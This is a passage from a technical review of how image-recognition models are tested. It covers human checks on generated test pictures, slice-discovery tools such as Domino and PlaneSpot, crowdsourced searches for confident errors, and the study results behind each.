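| Diffusion model, larger noise | Reported failures | Agreed valid | Valid and kept label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet teddy bear | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| ImageNet pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 |

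Overall, 162 of the 429 reported failures (38%) were confirmed. The confirmed share ranged from 4% to 86% with the same search method and underlying generator, so the average would be a poor guide for a new task. Maryam and colleagues suggest that small, simple pictures give a diffusion model too little detail to work with. Digits may also be easier to turn into one another, since two of them can differ by a single stroke. Even with detailed photographs, assessors judged that nearly half of the valid teddy-bear pictures no longer showed a teddy bear.

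The human check can also reverse a comparison between tools. On handwritten digits with the larger noise setting, all three kinds of generator had a reported failure for nearly every seed. People confirmed 42 failures from the generative adversarial network, 36 from the variational autoencoder and 12 from the diffusion model. A tester who looked only at speed and raw counts would have chosen the diffusion model, because it needed the fewest rounds of search to reach a misclassification.

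The larger noise setting produced more confirmed failures for the small photographs and teddy bears, but fewer for the house numbers. With the smaller setting, the diffusion model produced only 66 reported house-number failures, but 15 were confirmed, nearly four times as many as with the larger setting. Maryam and colleagues found no clear overall effect of noise on validity or label preservation, so testers would have to inspect a sample from each setting before choosing one.

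### Weaknesses of the human standard

These studies treat people's answers as correct, but those answers can be unreliable. With only two assessors per picture, one careless answer is enough to remove a picture from the results. Both studies admitted only workers with good records and included an attention check, an easy question that reveals people clicking at random. These precautions don't help when the picture itself is ambiguous.

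Ambiguous pictures are common. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the two assessors agreed on the validity of only 68 to 76% of the house-number pictures, depending on the generator. The researchers discarded the rest, although a classifier's mistake may be excusable when people disagree about the picture. How researchers handle these pictures also changes the percentage they report as valid. For Sinvad's 20 pizza pictures, the assessors agreed on 10 and judged 6 of those valid. Riccio and Tonella counted only the agreed pictures, so they reported 60%. Maryam and colleagues divided by all reported failures, which would have given 30%.

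The pictures covered a narrow range of subjects. All of Riccio and Tonella's started as a 5 or a pizza, and the ImageNet part of the later study covered only pizzas and teddy bears. Neither study tested pictures of roads. Many industrial tasks also require more knowledge than recognising a pizza does.

Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, worked on one such task. A company in South Korea uses image models to find faults in power-grid equipment and wanted to know how well they would work in Canadian weather. It used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow to 847 photographs. After about three hours of training, two labellers checked the results for distortion, missing equipment and invented objects. They could not tell whether a cracked insulator in the original was still cracked in the snowy version, so the company's experts had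 to check that for every picture the labellers had passed.

The researchers measured the labellers' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people would agree on 50% of pictures by guessing and actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The power-grid labellers reached 0.69, which is usually considered substantial agreement. Training and written rules reduce ambiguity but do not remove it, so the researchers still had to discard about 13% of the pictures over disagreements.

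### Newer generators

The generators in these studies are old. The five that Riccio and Tonella tested predate the use of diffusion models in this kind of testing, and Maryam and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which came out in 2022. Later work suggests newer methods produce far fewer unusable images, at least for everyday objects.

The strongest result comes from *DILLEMA* (2025), which uses language models and diffusion models to alter existing pictures. People judged that 299 of 300 altered ImageNet pictures had kept their label. The evidence for driving scenes is thinner. The road was preserved in 98.9% of the cases on which assessors agreed, vehicles in all 24, and pedestrians in 11 of 13 (84.6%). Losing a pedestrian would seriously undermine a test of a pedestrian detector, because the detector would then be right to report nobody. Thirteen cases are too few to show how often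 this happens.

Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, compared a new generator, HyNeA, with older ones. HyNeA adds a small network to a diffusion model and adjusts that network separately for each picture. It rewards changes that push the classifier towards a chosen wrong answer and penalises changes to the rest of the picture. Assessors judged that 79% of HyNeA's pictures kept their label, compared with 46% for the diffusion generator from Maryam and colleagues and 29% for Mimicry, which blends the latent vectors of two classes.

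The size of the gap is uncertain. Only 20 people gave usable answers, split between two sets of pictures, and their kappa was 0.34, much lower than that of the power-grid labellers. The older diffusion generator contributed only two pictures to each set. Participants also saw the name of the expected object and answered whether it was present, whereas those in the earlier studies chose from a list. Naming the object may make people more willing to see it. HyNeA also needs access to the classifier's internal calculations, so it cannot be used for black-box testing.

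A simpler remedy is to restrict the existing search. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested truncation, which pulls each latent vector towards the average one:

new vector = average + ψ × (old vector − average)

With ψ = 1, truncation changes nothing. With ψ = 0.6, it moves a number that was 2 above the average to 1.2 above it. Pictures near the average are more typical, so people should find them easier to recognise. On handwritten digits, people accepted 11 of 25 pictures without truncation and 20 of 25 with ψ = 0.6. On small colour photographs, the number accepted rose from 13 to 17 of 25.

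Truncation also makes the pictures more alike. A standard measure of the differences between the accepted digits fell by about a fifth at ψ = 0.6. At ψ = 0.5, both this measure and the number of valid digits were lower, though with 25 pictures per setting, the difference in validity could be due to chance. A tester who moves the pictures too far towards the average will get clean ones that resemble those already in the test set, and may miss failures that occur only on unusual inputs.

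### Newer validators

Better generators produce fewer invalid pictures, but testers still have to find those that remain. HiL-TV, a tool by Ghobari and colleagues, divides this work between software and people. It compares each altered picture with its original using 13 measures, some based on pixels and others on features that a trained network extracts from the pictures. People label a first batch of pairs as valid or invalid, and a small classifier learns to predict their labels from the measures. The classifier then labels every pair for which its confidence is above a set level. People label a random batch of the remaining pairs, the classifier is retrained, and the process repeats until every pair is labeled.

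On the power-grid pictures, of which 54% were valid, the tool reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the pairs and 99% when they labelled 43%. On small photographs of cars and other objects, people had to label 49% of the pairs to reach 96% accuracy and 82% to reach 99%. These figures include the pairs people labelled, which the experiment counted as correct. In the two 96% results, the automatic labels alone were about 95% accurate for the power grid and 92% for the small photographs. The figures are also the best from 720 combinations of settings, and the researchers could identify the best only because they already had all the answers, which a new user would not have.

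The autoencoder's reconstruction error, one of the 13 measures, had almost no correlation with human judgements of validity (0.02 for the power-grid pictures and −0.09 for the small photographs). Ghobari and colleagues think that an autoencoder designed for each dataset might have done better, but point out that many companies lack the time or expertise to build one. The most useful measure for the power grid, a comparison of features from a trained network, had a correlation of 0.78 there but only 0.01 on the small photographs. A company therefore cannot simply adopt the measure and threshold that worked for someone else. HiL-TV also requires an original for every altered picture, so it cannot check pictures generated from scratch.

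Another approach is to check directly whether the expected object is still there, which *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) does with an automatic detector. To test the detector, the researchers generated 699 pictures without using it and divided them among seven people, who chose between the original label, the classifier's answer, both and neither. The "both" option is useful because a picture can contain two objects, so the classifier's answer may be reasonable even though the original object is still present.

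The detector and the people agreed on 521 pictures, or 75%. The detector rejected 99 pictures in which people could see the object, and passed 79 in which they could not. Wrongly rejecting a picture discards a valid test that might have revealed a real weakness. Wrongly passing one is a bigger problem, because a classifier that correctly fails to find the missing object will appear to have made a mistake. Only one person judged each picture, at about 100 pictures per person, so it is unclear how many of the 178 disagreements were the detector's errors rather than the person's.

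## From single errors to a described weakness

A folder of missed stop signs gives developers little to act on, whether a search tool collected them or the public reported them. A statement such as "the detector misses stop signs in snow" is more useful, because the company can then film more snowy roads for training or delay launching the car in places where it snows. But as Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) point out in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, if the statement is false and the detector handles snow as well as anything else, the company wastes its effort and may even make the detector worse on other roads.

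Finding the feature that a model's errors share can be vital in medicine. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe models that were trained to recognise collapsed lungs in chest X-rays but learned to look for the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. These models often miss collapsed lungs in patients who have no drain, which could be fatal.

Slice discovery software looks for such patterns. The hard part is finding a group with a high error rate whose members also share a feature people can name. A high error rate alone is trivial to find, since the group of all errors has an error rate of 100%.

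### Grouping the errors

Slice discovery starts with a set of labelled pictures and the model's output for each. The labels need checking first, since a repeated labelling mistake can look like a weakness of the model.

The software then turns each picture into an embedding. Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, normally uses CLIP for photographs. CLIP is trained on pictures and their captions, so that a picture and a matching phrase get similar embeddings. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot, which instead takes the activations in the last hidden layer of the model under test and compresses them to two numbers. These place each picture on a flat map, where pictures that the model treats alike lie close together. Only Domino suits black-box testing, since PlaneSpot needs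 those activations.

Next comes clustering. If the software grouped pictures by content alone, it would put all the snowy stop signs together, including those the detector found. Domino therefore groups them by content and error at once. It assumes that each group has a typical region of the embedding space, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of model outputs. It scores how well a picture fits a group by multiplying four terms:

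fit = group's share of all pictures × P(embedding | group) × P(correct label | group)^γ × P(model's output | group)^γ

The software adjusts the groups until they fit the set of pictures as well as possible. The number γ sets how much the errors count relative to the content. Suppose the content of a picture with a missed stop sign fits two equally large groups equally well, but the detector misses 80% of the signs in the first group and 20% in the second. With γ = 1, the picture is four times as likely to belong to the first group as to the second. With γ = 10, the setting that Johnson and colleagues used, it is about a million times as likely. A high γ therefore separates errors from successes sharply, even when the pictures look similar.

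PlaneSpot does something similar. It adds the model's confidence in the correct class to each picture's two map coordinates, then clusters the pictures on all three values.

The methods then rank the groups. Domino starts with the groups where the model's outputs differ most from the correct labels. PlaneSpot scores each group by multiplying its error rate by its number of errors. A group of 10 pictures with 9 errors scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, while a group of 200 with 80 errors scores 0.4 × 80 = 32, so the larger group comes first even though its error rate is lower.

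The last step is to describe each group. Domino averages the embeddings of the group's pictures and subtracts the average for their class, since otherwise the best description of a group of stop signs would probably be "stop sign". It then searches a long list of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the result, so it can't return a description that isn't on the list. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a newer method that explains groups through named concepts, compares its explanations with those of Domino and Bias-to-Text. Bias-to-Text captions every picture, then extracts keywords separately from the captions of pictures the model got right and those it got wrong.

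PlaneSpot leaves the description to people, and so does Spotlight, which d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022) presented in *The Spotlight*. Spotlight searches the model's last hidden layer for the one region with the highest average error, instead of dividing up the whole set of pictures. The region must meet a minimum size, usually 2% of the pictures for image models. Spotlight then reduces the weight of the errors it has already covered and searches again. On a model that guessed gender from photographs of faces, the first three regions contained mostly faces in profile, young children, and faces in shadow or partly hidden. The minimum size matters because regions of about 0.1% of the data were too narrow to show a common feature, while regions of about 10% included too many pictures that the model handled well.

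### Tests with planted weaknesses

To test these methods, researchers need models whose weaknesses they already know. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with at least one known weak slice. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, Domino's top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35 to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool could give developers a false sense of security, because the model may also fail on slices the tool missed.

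Plumb and colleagues planted weaknesses by training models on deliberately wrong labels. In one example, they trained a model to detect whether a photograph contained an animal, and mislabelled all photographs of zebras and all photographs of elephants with people. The table shows the average share of planted weaknesses that each method recovered.

| Method | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
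| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |

The methods did much worse on photographs, even though the researchers relaxed the standard for them. For shapes, at least 80% of a group's pictures had to come from the planted slice, and the groups that met this test had to cover at least 80% of the slice. For photographs, both thresholds were 50%. The methods also found a smaller share of the weaknesses when a model had two or three instead of one, often because they merged separate weaknesses into a single group. A developer who looked at a group containing both zebras and elephants might conclude that the model was bad at animals in general.

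### What people conclude from a group

Planted weaknesses test whether software can recover a known group of pictures. In practice a person usually has to look at the group and write the sentence, and that sentence may be wrong. Johnson and colleagues tested people's sentences by calculating a performance gap:

performance gap = accuracy on the whole class − accuracy on the described group

One model in the study recognised tennis rackets in 86.6% of pictures that included people and 41.2% of those that did not. If a fifth of the pictures had no people, accuracy on the whole class would be 0.8 × 86.6 + 0.2 × 41.2 = 77.5%, and accuracy on "tennis rackets without people" would be 77.5 − 41.2 = 36.3 percentage points lower. If half of the pictures had no people, this gap would shrink to 22.7 points, because the weak group would pull the class average down further. The gap therefore depends partly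 on how common the group is in the test set.

Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning took part in the main experiment. The model's task was to recognise objects in everyday photographs, and the researchers chose five kinds: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind they took the top four slices from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of the model's errors, 60 slices in all. Each participant saw 12 slices, with up to 20 pictures from each, and did not know which method had produced them. For every slice, participants wrote one hypothesis describing where the model did badly, selected the pictures that matched it and rated how hard it was to write. Three people described each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

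To test a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank pictures of the same object by their similarity to the description. They went through the top 80 by hand and kept up to 40 that matched. They found at least 15 matching pictures for 136 of the 180 hypotheses and left out the other 44. For each remaining hypothesis, they compared the model's accuracy on the matching pictures with its accuracy on the 100 pictures most similar to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". They counted the hypothesis as correct if the gap was at least 20 points.

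By this measure, 35% of the hypotheses based on random errors were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino scored higher than PlaneSpot here, but PlaneSpot had recovered more of the planted weaknesses, so a method that does well in that kind of test may not be better at helping people.

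The percentages also depend on how the researchers chose the pictures for comparison. CLIP tends to select clear, typical views, and the model recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 most typical pictures but only 58% of all broccoli pictures. The researchers therefore tried two other checks, both of which compared each described group with the whole class. The second searched for pictures that fitted the description better than they fitted the plain class name, which tended to find harder examples.

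| Source of the slice | Pictures matching the description, out of 20 | Correct, main check | Correct, whole-class check | Correct, harder examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% | 53% | 89% |

The order stayed the same in all three checks, but Domino's figure ranged from 53% to 89%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that Domino helps than of how often its users are right.

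Participants found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions matched more of the pictures. But hypotheses that matched more pictures were not noticeably more likely to be correct. For the two methods together, the rank correlation between the number of matching pictures and the performance gap was close to zero (0.08). When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from these methods.

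People also described the same images differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, including one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions differed. The researchers counted two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they were, so agreement would have been lower under a stricter rule.

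### Why a fitting description can be wrong

Plumb and colleagues illustrate the problem with pictures that show zebras and people together. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 such pictures and the model gets 900 right. A method that looks for errors may return the other 100 as a group. Everyone who sees the group will agree that it shows zebras with people, but the model's accuracy on it is 0% because the method selected only pictures the model got wrong. The model's accuracy on all 1,000 pictures is 90%, and if its accuracy on the whole class is also 90%, there is no performance gap.

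A tester therefore has to measure the model's accuracy on new pictures that match the description, chosen without regard to whether the model gets them right. Johnson and colleagues did this, and the people who decided which pictures matched did not know the model's error rate on them.

Fresh pictures can still mislead if they all resemble the ones that suggested the hypothesis. If every missed sign in the snow was also far away, a search for similar pictures will return more distant signs in snow, and the detector will miss those too. Johnson and colleagues suggest searching for examples that contradict the hypothesis, though they did not test whether this helps. For the stop signs, these would be snowy signs that the detector found and signs that it missed in clear weather. These pictures can refute or sharpen a description, but they can't be used to measure the gap in accuracy, because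 deliberately picking successes distorts the result just as picking errors does. Some tools, such as AdaVision, let people test and revise their hypotheses while the search is running.

### Starting from the operational design domain

People can also name the categories first and then have software look for errors in them. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) begin with the kind of attributes that safety experts use to describe an operational design domain. For pedestrians, these include age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour and whether the image is blurred.

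Driving datasets rarely record such details, so the researchers cut each pedestrian out of the picture and let CLIP choose between pairs of labels such as "young" and "adult". They then used a program called SliceLine to calculate the model's error rate for every attribute and every pair of attributes. Nine attributes with two values each give 18 single slices and 144 pairs. SliceLine ranks them with a score that rewards a high error rate and penalises small slices:

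score = 0.95 × (slice error − average error) / average error − 0.05 × (pictures outside the slice / pictures inside it)

Suppose a model misses 10% of 1,000 pedestrians. A slice of 200 of these pedestrians with an error rate of 25% scores 0.95 × 1.5 − 0.05 × 4 = 1.23. A slice of 20 with an error rate of 40% scores only 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 49 = 0.40.

CLIP's labels are often wrong, which can hide a weakness. If a model has trouble with hats but many of the people labelled as wearing one are bareheaded, the error rate for the "hat" group will look too low. The researchers therefore checked a sample of 60 labels for each attribute and used the results to correct the error rates:

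true error = (E₁ × p₀ − E₀ × (1 − p₁)) / (p₁ + p₀ − 1)

Here E₁ is the error rate among pictures that CLIP labels "hat" and E₀ the rate among those it labels "no hat", while p₁ and p₀ are the shares of those labels that are correct. If E₁ is 33%, E₀ is 4%, p₁ is 0.6 and p₀ is 0.95, the corrected error rate for people in hats is 54%. The formula assumes that the model does equally well on hats CLIP recognises and hats it misses. This assumption can fail because a dark or blurred picture may be hard for both the model and CLIP, and the researchers found that it sometimes did fail.

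They first tried the method on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, which people had already labelled with attributes such as hats and beards. The image classifier under test should have answered "person" every time, and did for 94% of the pictures. The top seven slices all involved hats, and they included the six worst slices according to the human labels. For women in hats, the true error rate was 69%. The estimate from CLIP's labels alone was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. The correction can also overshoot. For people with a hat and no beard, it gave 69%, when the true figure was 51%. The classifier had called many of the misclassified pictures "artifact", probably because it focused on the hat. That answer is defensible for a picture that contains a hat, so part of this weakness may lie in the choice of labels.

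On the same photographs, Domino's top slice contained 64% of the classifier's errors, and its suggested descriptions included "a band photo of a person". Spotlight's top slice had an error rate of 92% but no description. A third method, SVM-FD, did identify people wearing hats. The comparison favours the new method because the researchers defined the true slices using the same attributes that the new method searches. Domino and Spotlight may have found real weaknesses that those attributes do not cover, but nobody could say what they were.

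The researchers then tested three models on pedestrians in road and rail scenes, leaving out those who appeared very small. For each model, the table shows the slice with the highest corrected error rate among its top five slices.

| Model and dataset | Pedestrians missed on average | Worst slice | Missed in that slice | CLIP labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector, BDD100k (roads) | 5.7% | Partly hidden, not blurred | 22% | "Not blurred": 48% |
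| Segmentation model, Cityscapes (roads) | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 10% | "Dark skin": 55% |
| Segmentation model, RailSem19 (railways) | 64% | Young, dark skin | 100% | "Young": 42%; "dark skin": 56% |

Gannamaneni and colleagues present these as systematic weaknesses, but the last column gives reason for caution. About half of the labels behind the worst slices were wrong when checked by hand. The published figures for the railway slice also imply that the correction produced an error rate of about 110%, which the researchers seem to have capped at 100%. The first result is more secure for hidden pedestrians, because that information came from the dataset and not from CLIP. The finding about dark skin in Cityscapes would be serious if true, but many of the scenes are grey, and CLIP may have confused skin colour with poor light. To settle this, someone would have to label skin colour and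 lighting by hand and compare pedestrians in similar light.

When slices start from expert categories, their descriptions exist before anyone looks at the errors, so three people cannot interpret the same slice in three ways, and developers know what kind of picture to collect next. Membership of a slice depends on the attributes rather than the model's errors, so the error rate includes the pictures that the model got right, which avoids the zebra problem. Developers still need fresh pictures, because the worst of 162 slices will often, by chance, look worse than it is.

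The method cannot find a weakness that the experts did not list, just as a simulator search cannot find failures outside its parameters. Longer combinations also become hard to judge, because going from pairs to triples would add 672 slices to the 162, and many would contain too few pictures.

### Letting a language model propose the categories

Several newer methods use language models to extend the list. HiBug (2023) uses a GPT-based model to assign attributes to pictures, and its 2025 successor, HiBug2, adds an efficient search for combinations of attributes on which the tested model does badly. *GH-ESD* (2025), from researchers at Apple, uses a language model to propose hypotheses about relations between objects, which could include "pedestrians standing behind parked cars". A vision-language model finds the objects that fit each hypothesis, and a statistical test checks whether errors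 are more common among them. The researchers also published a set of expert-defined slices for object detection and segmentation, whereas earlier tests mostly used whole-image classification.

*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) uses a language model to remind engineers of conditions they might overlook. GPT-5.5 Thinking proposed risky conditions for pedestrian detection in German cities, and a manual review reduced them to six that simple software could recognise: night, pedestrians near or behind vehicles, small or distant pedestrians, motion blur, glare and crowds. The review dropped pedestrian crossings because the available software could not identify them reliably. Each condition received a weight based partly on how severe and how common the danger was, and the method selected the 200 highest-scoring frames from 1,000 recorded on real roads.

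Of these frames, 98.5% contained a missed pedestrian in one of the listed conditions, compared with 34.0% of 200 frames chosen at random. Most of that difference arises because Hüger counted a frame only if it met one of the conditions. Just 366 of the 1,000 frames did, so about 37% of a random sample could count, and nearly all of those frames contained a miss. The small detector missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random sample, so almost any frame with several pedestrians would have contained a miss.

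The more useful part of the method is that testers must report which conditions the data barely covers. Only two of the 1,000 frames showed night and three showed glare, so Hüger states that the results provide little evidence about either. A method that only clusters errors could easily miss this gap, because conditions that are rare in the data produce very few errors to cluster.

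## Failures that people find themselves

Slice discovery needs a supply of errors to group, but the usual ways of collecting them tend to miss errors that a model makes with high confidence, which researchers call unknown unknowns. Suppose a detector mistakes a stop sign covered in stickers for an advertisement and reports 99% confidence. A mining tool that ranks recordings by the model's uncertainty will put this picture near the bottom of its list, so nobody will check it. An error made with low confidence is called a known unknown, because the low score is a warning.

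In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues trace a model's confident errors mainly to differences between its training data and the cases it is later used on. If every wolf in the training images is in snow and every dog is on grass, the model may label a husky in snow as a wolf with high confidence. Its confidence scores don't reveal the mistake, so the correct answer has to come from an oracle, such as a human labeler. One way to find such errors is to pay people to look for them.

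### Paying people to beat a classifier

In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost tested this on classifiers that keep advertisements off offensive web pages. Fewer than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech. If a classifier gets 5% of each kind of page wrong, a random sample of 20,000 pages will include about 20 with hate speech, and the classifier will miss one of them. To find it, a reviewer would also have to go through about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flagged.

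The researchers instead asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to find pages that the classifier would get wrong. They paid one cent for every five submissions and up to 50 cents for each error that trusted reviewers confirmed. At first, workers waited minutes or hours for a verdict and couldn't tell whether their approach was working, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's answer immediately. Workers then submitted mainly false alarms, harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hate speech, because these are easy to find. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then split the task in two, so that workers looking for missed hate speech could no longer earn anything from false alarms.

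In the final version, the bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. An error at nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one at 75% earned less. This gave workers a reason to look for unknown unknowns.

For comparison, reviewers checked a sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence scores. They found errors in 9% of the pages checked for hate speech and 16% of those checked for adult content, compared with 27% and just over 25% of the pages that workers submitted. These percentages don't measure effort, because workers saw the classifier's answer first and could drop a page before submitting it. The confidence scores are better evidence for the method. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier was 100% confident that the page was harmless, while most errors in the reviewers' sample were near misses.

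Attenberg and colleagues also checked whether the workers had found only oddities. They trained a new classifier on some of these errors to tell missed offensive pages from false alarms, and it did well on the rest, so the errors shared patterns. It did badly on the errors from the reviewers' sample, which suggests that the two methods find different weaknesses. Some of the regularity may come from the workers, since someone who has just earned 50 cents for a page is likely to look for similar ones.

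Google set a similar challenge for photographs in 2021, inviting people to search a public collection for pictures that models confidently mislabel. The search covered 24 labels. Android Police's *machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (2021) describes two kinds of these pictures. "Rare" pictures show things that may be missing from a model's training data, such as an obscure breed of dog. "Tricky" pictures have a confusing angle or framing, but a person can easily tell from the context what they show.

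### Asking questions until a model fails

In visual question answering, a model answers written questions about a picture. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) had Mechanical Turk workers question the model that had won the 2020 competition. Each worker saw a photograph, typed a question and got the model's answer immediately. They continued until the model was wrong or they had tried at least ten questions. For a photograph of a cat, a question in the standard test is whether the cat looks happy, while a worker asked how many cartoon drawings were on its tie. The correct answer is four, but three other models later answered one, one and two.

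Two other people then checked that the model's answer was wrong and that the question was valid, meaning that the picture was both necessary and sufficient to answer it. "What is the person doing?" fails this test if several people are doing different things. A third person settled disagreements. Ten more people then answered each question, and a model's answer earned a score based on how many of them agreed with it:

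score = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

Workers claimed 33,074 errors, and the checkers confirmed 28,522 (86%). In the study by Maryam and colleagues, people confirmed only 38% of the failures that a diffusion-model search reported. The tasks are very different, but one reason for the gap is that the workers did not alter the photographs, so none could become unrecognisable or need a different label.

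| | Ordinary questions | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 91% |
| The model that workers questioned | 74% | 10% |
| A second copy of the same design, trained separately | 71% | 27% |
| A model that can read text in pictures | 68% | 34% |

The model that people questioned scored 10% rather than zero because of partial credit. When all ten people agreed on the answer, it was right about 0.1% of the time. The second copy did much better, so some of the questions exploited quirks of the first one. Sheng and colleagues say it may also have done better because they used some of the adversarial questions to choose the best version of every model except the original. But the other models that combined pictures and text scored between 25% and 34%, so they shared many of the original's weaknesses. A program that ignored the picture and always gave the most common answer for the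 type of question, such as "2" for a number, would have scored 27%.

None of these scores estimates how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the test contains only questions that one model got wrong.

Li, Lei and colleagues, in *Adversarial VQA* (2021), tested whether training on such questions makes a model harder to fool. They ran three rounds, retraining their models after each one, and picked one of three models at random for every question so that workers couldn't adapt to a single model. Workers needed an average of 1.6 attempts to fool a model in the first round, 1.5 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Training on all the new questions raised one model's accuracy on the adversarial test from 19% to 24%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 73%.

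Newer models have narrowed the gap. *FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025) tested PaliGemma, a vision-language model that Google released in 2024, on the questions that Sheng and colleagues had collected. It scored 30% at first. After further training on ordinary questions, it scored 50% on Sheng and colleagues' questions and 86% on ordinary ones. PaliGemma has only three billion parameters, so its score is a poor guide to what the much larger models of 2026 can do.

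### Driving by a network's output

In *A-Eye*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2022) had people look for errors that could cause an accident. Two people drove the same car in CARLA, a driving simulator, each with their own steering wheel and pedals. The first driver saw only the car's speed, the current traffic light and the output of a segmentation network, which shows the road, vehicles and pedestrians as patches of colour. The second driver saw the normal view and, like a driving instructor, braked or steered if the first was about to do something dangerous.

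Each intervention marked a possible corner case, the researchers' term for a critical, rare or unusual situation that is difficult for perception software. The computer saved the three seconds before each intervention, and the drivers recorded whether the cause was an overlooked pedestrian, an overlooked vehicle, a broken traffic rule or boredom. The second driver thus noticed an error and judged whether it mattered at the same time.

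To get errors quickly, the researchers used a network trained for only five passes through the data. With this network, the second driver intervened every 3.3 km on average. The researchers selected 50 corner cases involving pedestrians, 1,500 frames in total, and replaced the same number of ordinary training frames with them. They then trained a new network from scratch for 200 passes. Because the corner cases contained many pedestrians, the researchers also trained a network on ordinary scenes with about as many pedestrians. The table gives the intersection over union for pedestrians, calculated here over pixels instead of boxes.

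| Training data | 21 new corner cases | 21 ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.0% | 49.4% |
| With more pedestrians | 54.0% | 55.9% |
| With corner cases | 56.8% | 53.8% |

Kowol and colleagues write that adding pedestrians alone had no positive effect, but by their own figures it produced about three quarters of the improvement on corner cases. The corner cases themselves added less than three percentage points to that improvement and lowered performance on ordinary scenes by two points. With so few test scenes, either difference could be due to chance.

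The method also misses errors that a person can compensate for. The network sometimes marked a vehicle or pedestrian where there was none. Drivers learned to ignore these false detections because earlier frames had shown an empty road, but a planner might have braked. Similarly, a person using the Tempe car's object list to drive would probably have remembered where the woman had been a moment earlier, but Uber's software did not keep track of this.

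### Reports from users

People who use a system may come across conditions that its developers never tested. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a passport camera that checks whether travellers are wearing glasses. Travellers could type a short report whenever the camera was wrong. The researchers built a tool called Deblinder to help developers make sense of such reports.

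Deblinder extracts key phrases from the reports and uses embeddings to place them on a map, so "frames" appears near "rims" and "hat" near "helmet". A developer reads the reports that contain a phrase and groups those that seem to have the same cause. Each group has a hypothesis, such as "the detector misses glasses with clear frames".

The reports alone can't confirm this hypothesis. Like the group of zebra pictures, they cover only errors, and the people pictured may share some other feature, such as wearing their glasses low on the face. Deblinder therefore lets developers search the photo site Flickr for new pictures of people in clear frames and count how many the detector gets right, which gives a rough idea of how widespread the problem is. Developers can also edit a picture, for example by darkening the frames, and see whether the detector's answer changes. This is better evidence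 of the cause because the rest of the picture stays the same.

The main experiment used a glasses detector that was over 99% accurate. The researchers showed crowd workers pictures that the detector had already got wrong and asked why it had failed, collecting 163 reports. The experiment therefore tested how well people explain errors, not whether they notice them. Ten practitioners, eight of them PhD students, then used Deblinder in sessions of up to an hour. All ten found consistent failures with supporting evidence, and training on more pictures of the kinds they identified improved the detector.

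In real use, people would report only the failures they notice. A traveller will complain if the camera wrongly prompts them to remove glasses, but one whose glasses it misses will walk through and may never know about the error.

*fAIlureNotes* (Moore, Liao and Subramonyam, 2023) found that designers rarely look for AI failures before launch. In interviews, ten designers, user researchers and product managers said that the work was slow and that they lacked the technical knowledge and tools for it. Several instead released an early version and waited for complaints.

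The researchers' tool, fAIlureNotes, starts from a particular user, such as a tourist in Germany who photographs objects to learn their names. The designer marks what the app should recognise in a photo, runs the model and gets a list of mismatches sorted by type. An image generator can supply more pictures of similar scenes, but someone has to check that they are valid. The designer's expectations are the standard for correct output, so a missed pretzel counts as a failure even if the model's developers never included pretzels among its categories.

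### Having software find more of the same

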